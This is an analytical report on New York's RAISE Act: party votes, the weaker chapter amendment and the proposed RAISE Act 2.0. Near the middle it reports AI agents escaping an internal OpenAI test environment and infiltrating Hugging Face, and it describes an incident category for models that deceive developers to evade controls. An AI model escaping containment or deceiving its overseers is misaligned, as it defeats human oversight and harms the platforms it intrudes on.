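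In November 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, Bores argued for it in the *Buffalo News* with Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) compared the act to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead. They argued that such rules make construction safe without stopping it, and that governments had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media.

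These arguments would work equally well anywhere in the state. The union connection may have given the bill some appeal to public employees in Buffalo, but the article named no upstate legislator who supported it.

Borrello spoke at more length a year later about another AI bill, which both houses passed in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI was affecting their hiring and business practices. According to *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), in the western New York newspaper The Post-Journal, Borrello called the bill "very onerous" and objected to its fine of $500 a day. He thought the Labor Department could get the information through a survey. He also questioned how an employer could tell whether AI had affected hiring, for example if the employer used ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of paying someone.

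Hinchey, a Democrat from Kingston in the Hudson Valley, sponsored the reporting bill. She and Borrello both represented districts outside the New York City area and had both cosponsored the RAISE Act, but Borrello voted against the reporting bill. Two Assembly Republicans from his part of the state, Andrew Molitor and Joe Sempolinski, also voted no.

Borrello's objection fits the idea that he opposed S1169A, but not the RAISE Act, because of the cost to ordinary businesses. A fine of $500 a day adds up to $182,500 a year, a serious cost for a business with 60 employees. Borrello did not compare the bills himself, so this is a plausible reading of his record, not his stated reason.

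### Empire AI, chip plants and data centers

No upstate member seems to have argued publicly for or against the bill by citing its possible effect on local investment in AI, such as the Empire AI computing center in Buffalo, chip plants or data centers.

Bores, a Manhattan member, made the only direct link between the bill and Empire AI, telling Andrews that the bill was consistent with the state's investment in the center. But the summary of his June 2025 radio interview on Capitol Pressroom lists the bill and the status of Empire AI as separate topics. His article with Spence did not mention Empire AI, chip plants or data centers, although it ran in a Buffalo newspaper, where Empire AI would have been an obvious topic.

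Sponsorship around Buffalo was also unremarkable. Burke and William Conrad sponsored the bill, making two of the five Assembly Democrats from Erie County, which includes the city, or 40%, compared with 44% of all Assembly Democrats. None of the county's three senators sponsored it. If local members had thought the bill would clearly help or hurt the center, their sponsorship would probably have been more unusual, but five Assembly members and three senators are too few to rule out a modest effect.

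## What the parties did after passage

After June 2025, Democrats did most of the visible arguing over how strict the RAISE Act should be. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature replace its terms with weaker ones. In October 2026 the act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, proposed a much stricter version. Republican senators voted almost unanimously for Hochul's changes. Apart from that vote, Republican state legislators seem to have said almost nothing in public about the law, even while Republicans in Washington were trying to override state AI laws.

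### The signing deal

The sponsors campaigned for the bill during part of the six months before the signing. On 31 July they cited a warning from Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, Gounardes (2025) accused big technology companies and venture capitalists of funding a "disinformation campaign" to kill the bill. The statement did not criticize Republicans or the governor.

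Hochul explained her terms in an approval memo, a note that a governor can attach to a signed bill. She raised concerns about the bill and made her signature conditional on chapter amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo's last line: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

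The memo was detailed enough to cover what a company could say in an incident report about a model that an unrelated party had modified. The chapter amendment omits that term, so the two sides were apparently still adjusting details after the signing.

The final law closely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as Cooley notes. That act grew out of Scott Wiener's more modest successor to SB 1047. Matching California let companies use many of the same documents in both states and weakened the complaint that states would impose conflicting rules. But New York gave up much of what had made its bill stricter.

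The negotiations were private, so it is not clear who asked for each change.

### What the chapter amendment changed

The chapter amendment was A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. Its text, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, repeals everything the RAISE Act added to the General Business Law and replaces it with a new article.

| Term | June 2025 text | Chapter amendment |
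|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No separate rule |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training such models | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must follow its own published safety framework |
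| Size of catastrophe | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if there is evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
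| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Registration and fees | None | Registration every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The biggest loss was probably the ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk. Under the June text, a court could have decided whether a release did so. The new text lets the attorney general sue a company that fails to publish its framework, misleads people about it or doesn't follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews test results before a release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that sets them too high can release a dangerous model without breaking its own rules.

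Maximum fines fell by 90%. For any company subject to the full duties, the fine for a first violation can now be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the clause on the attorney general's fines mentions only large developers.

The revenue test also changed which developers count as large. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on training and had no product to sell would have had every duty under the June text, but it has only the lighter ones under the new text. However, the new text applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a qualifying model. Under the June text, it became one only after finishing.

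Under the narrower definition of an incident, a developer would usually not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The main exception for incidents without casualties applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment at OpenAI and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). On its original schedule, the June text would have been in force by then, and the breakout probably would have counted as a critical failure of the company's controls. Under the new definition, OpenAI could have argued that no reportable incident had occurred, even if the law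 had already been in force.

Some of the changes made the law stricter or addressed questions Republicans raised in the Assembly debate. With the threshold at 50, Jacob Blumencranz's example of a crash with 87 deaths could count. Mary Beth Walsh had asked about a federal law, and the new text lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but only for incident reports. Nothing suggests that either member prompted the changes.

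The new office can write further rules, and the public can report incidents to it. Starting in 2028, it must send a yearly report to legislative leaders of both parties and to the senior Republican on each house's technology committee. Fees pay for the office, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found no such charge in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law.

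The June text apparently took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it was signed, and was in force for about a week. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

### The votes on the amendment

The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026 by 58 to 1, the same total as in June. The bill again had a quick reading, and nobody speaks about it in the Senate's transcript.

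| Vote | Democrats: yes / no | Republicans: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, June 2025 | 37 / 1 | 21 / 0 |
| Senate, January 2026 | 37 / 0 | 21 / 1 |
| Assembly, June 2025 | 95 / 0 | 24 / 22 |
| Assembly, March 2026 | Passed, split unknown | Passed, split unknown |

The party figures for January come from the names in FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026). Jeremy Cooney, the Democrat who cast the only no vote in June, voted yes in January, when he was presiding over the session. He gave no reason for the switch. The weaker terms may have persuaded him, or his June vote may have been a mistake.

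The only opponent in January was Mark Walczyk, a Republican who had voted for the stricter text in June. His vote probably had little to do with AI, because he opposed 10 of the 17 bills in that day's quick readings and was the only opponent of six of them. He could also have disliked something new in the amendment, such as the fees or the extra state office.

Both Republican cosponsors in the Senate, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, voted yes. So did all seven Republicans who voted in the Rules Committee, including their leader, Robert Ortt. The committee approved the bill 19 to 0.

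Republicans contested other bills that day. All 22 voted against another Democratic chapter amendment to the General Business Law, Andrew Lanza laid aside a bill on correction law, and Palumbo cast the only vote against an insurance bill. Republicans had the same options on the AI amendment, but only Walczyk used any of them.

The January Senate vote, however, adds little to what the June vote showed about Republican opinion on AI safety. A yes vote in June was for creating new duties for AI companies, while a yes vote in January was mostly for loosening duties that were already law. A Republican who regretted the RAISE Act had good reason to vote yes in January, and so did one who supported it and was content with the governor's terms.

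The January vote was a harder test for Democrats who wanted strict rules. They could have voted no in protest, but none of the 37 who voted did. Kristen Gonzalez, Michelle Hinchey, Rachel May and Lea Webb, who had all cosponsored the RAISE Act late, voted for the weaker terms. But Hochul had already signed the act in reliance on the deal, and breaking it would have made her less likely to trust the legislature's promises on other bills. The Democrats' votes show that they accepted the deal, but they may still have preferred the stricter terms.

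Gounardes was the amendment's only Senate sponsor, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, so the absence of Republican sponsors does not suggest that Borrello or Palumbo had turned against the law. PRIA lists only one version of the text, which suggests that the legislature passed the deal as Gounardes introduced it.

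The Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March. BillSponsor and PRIA record its passage but not a vote count, so it is unclear whether any of the 22 Republicans who voted no in June switched to yes. Even a full roll call would be hard to interpret, because a member who thought the June text went too far could have voted yes to weaken it, or no again because the amendment still left a state AI law in place.

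Republicans did not become more willing to regulate AI in general. In June 2026 the Senate passed the AI hiring-report bill by only 38 to 22, and the Assembly passed it by 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal. Nearly all the Senate opposition was probably Republican, judging by the vote total.

### What Republican legislators said

None of the five Republican cosponsors appears to have commented publicly on the RAISE Act after June 2025. The same is true of the six Republicans who questioned Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, during the debate. Borrello's remarks in 2026 about burdens on business concerned the hiring bill. Some of these members may have discussed the law in newsletters, local interviews or conversations with constituents, but any such remarks drew little attention.

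The parties had obvious occasions to speak. In the summer of 2025, the US Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the federal tax bill. Later that year, Republicans in Congress dropped a similar measure from a defense bill, according to aggregoctt's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a repost of a news article. The article describes President Trump as opposed to AI safety laws like the RAISE Act and reports that some Republicans had pushed for compromises that would let states protect children or prevent fraud.

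Michaelle Solages, a Democrat who is the Assembly's deputy majority leader and was a late cosponsor of the RAISE Act, made the clearest comment of any Albany legislator. In BPHA Caucus' *Assemblywoman Solages Release Statement Regarding Rejection of AI Moratorium*, she called the US Senate's rejection of the moratorium a win for states' rights and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. She cited hiring, loans and school screening as examples, none of which the RAISE Act covers.

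Republicans often make the same argument about states' rights, so a New York Republican who had voted for the act could have used it to defend the law, but only by disagreeing publicly with Trump. The 45 Republicans who voted yes would have had to explain their votes if they attacked the law. Silence avoided both problems, but indifference would explain it just as well, since the law affects few companies and most voters had probably never heard of it.

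Walsh does not seem to have used the federal proposals to say whether she wanted a national safety law or only a block on state ones.

### RAISE Act 2.0

On 15 May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment, Gounardes tried to restore what the sponsors had given up by introducing a bill to have outside verifiers check whether companies complied with the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* (2026) also lists no cosponsors, and it identifies a matching Assembly bill from Jordan Wright, a Manhattan Democrat. The Senate bill went to the Internet and Technology Committee and stayed there, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to third party verification of compliance with transparency and safety requirements* (2026).

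At the end of October, Gounardes and Wright introduced a much broader bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop quotes a statement in which Gounardes said, "It's time to rein in the AI arms race." The bill would apply to frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. That would include a well-funded laboratory with no public product, which has only light duties under the revenue test.

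StateScoop and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describe these main additions:

- State-licensed examiners, independent of the companies, would check safety practices and risk assessments.
- Companies would report every quarter on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research they had automated.
- They would assess risks every 90 days and notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in research automation.
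- The state's new AI office could limit the computing power a company used for training models or for automated research when that was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.
- Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

The examiners would restore, in a stronger form, the outside audits that the sponsors removed in June 2025. The court orders would partly replace the release ban, but the state would have to act, whereas the ban applied automatically. The daily fines would exceed the June text's maximum after ten days. The authority to limit computing power would go beyond even the first version of the RAISE Act, which regulated how companies managed risk but did not let the state restrict how fast they worked.

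Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were one of the bill's most important parts, because regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Those limits are a good argument for examiners with legal powers. The case for limiting computing power is less settled, because officials would have to judge when a company's research had become too dangerous and how large a cut would help.

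The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November 2026, BKReader reported, and no vote on it had been reported by early December. The legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

Both sponsors are Democrats, and no Republican appears to have responded to the proposal. It would be a better test of Republican opinion than the chapter amendment because it would greatly increase state power over a few companies without affecting ordinary businesses. A Republican who voted for the RAISE Act because it sounded like a modest planning requirement could easily oppose the new proposal.

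### Whether the parties disagreed about how strict to be

The dispute that decided the law's terms was mainly among Democrats. Hochul used her veto power to get weaker terms. The sponsors accepted them, and then Gounardes tried to make the law stricter again. No Republican legislator is known to have asked for a specific cut in June 2025 or during the talks with the governor.

Twenty-two Republicans voted against the bill in the Assembly, which shows some disagreement between the parties, but that disagreement had little effect on the text. Because Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office, the bargaining would have taken place among them even if every Republican had wanted a weaker bill.

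The sponsors and their allies instead described the dispute as one between the public and the technology industry. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature weaken the law. The next day, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, praised the signing as a victory over super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The companies may have failed to stop the bill but got much of what they wanted in its terms. The talks were private, so it is impossible to say how much the companies influenced Hochul.

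National politics followed party lines more closely. Trump and his allies in Congress wanted to block state laws, and according to aggregoctt's repost, Bores became the main target of LTF, a super PAC opposed to his approach to AI. But the seat in Congress that LTF was trying to stop him from winning as a Democrat was in heavily Democratic Manhattan, where the Democratic primary usually decides who wins.

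Hochul and the sponsors may have moved closer since then. In September 2026 she announced the AI office's first full-time hire and said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration site for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Hochul does not appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act 2.0, and a mandatory kill switch would be a much smaller step than letting officials limit a company's computing power.
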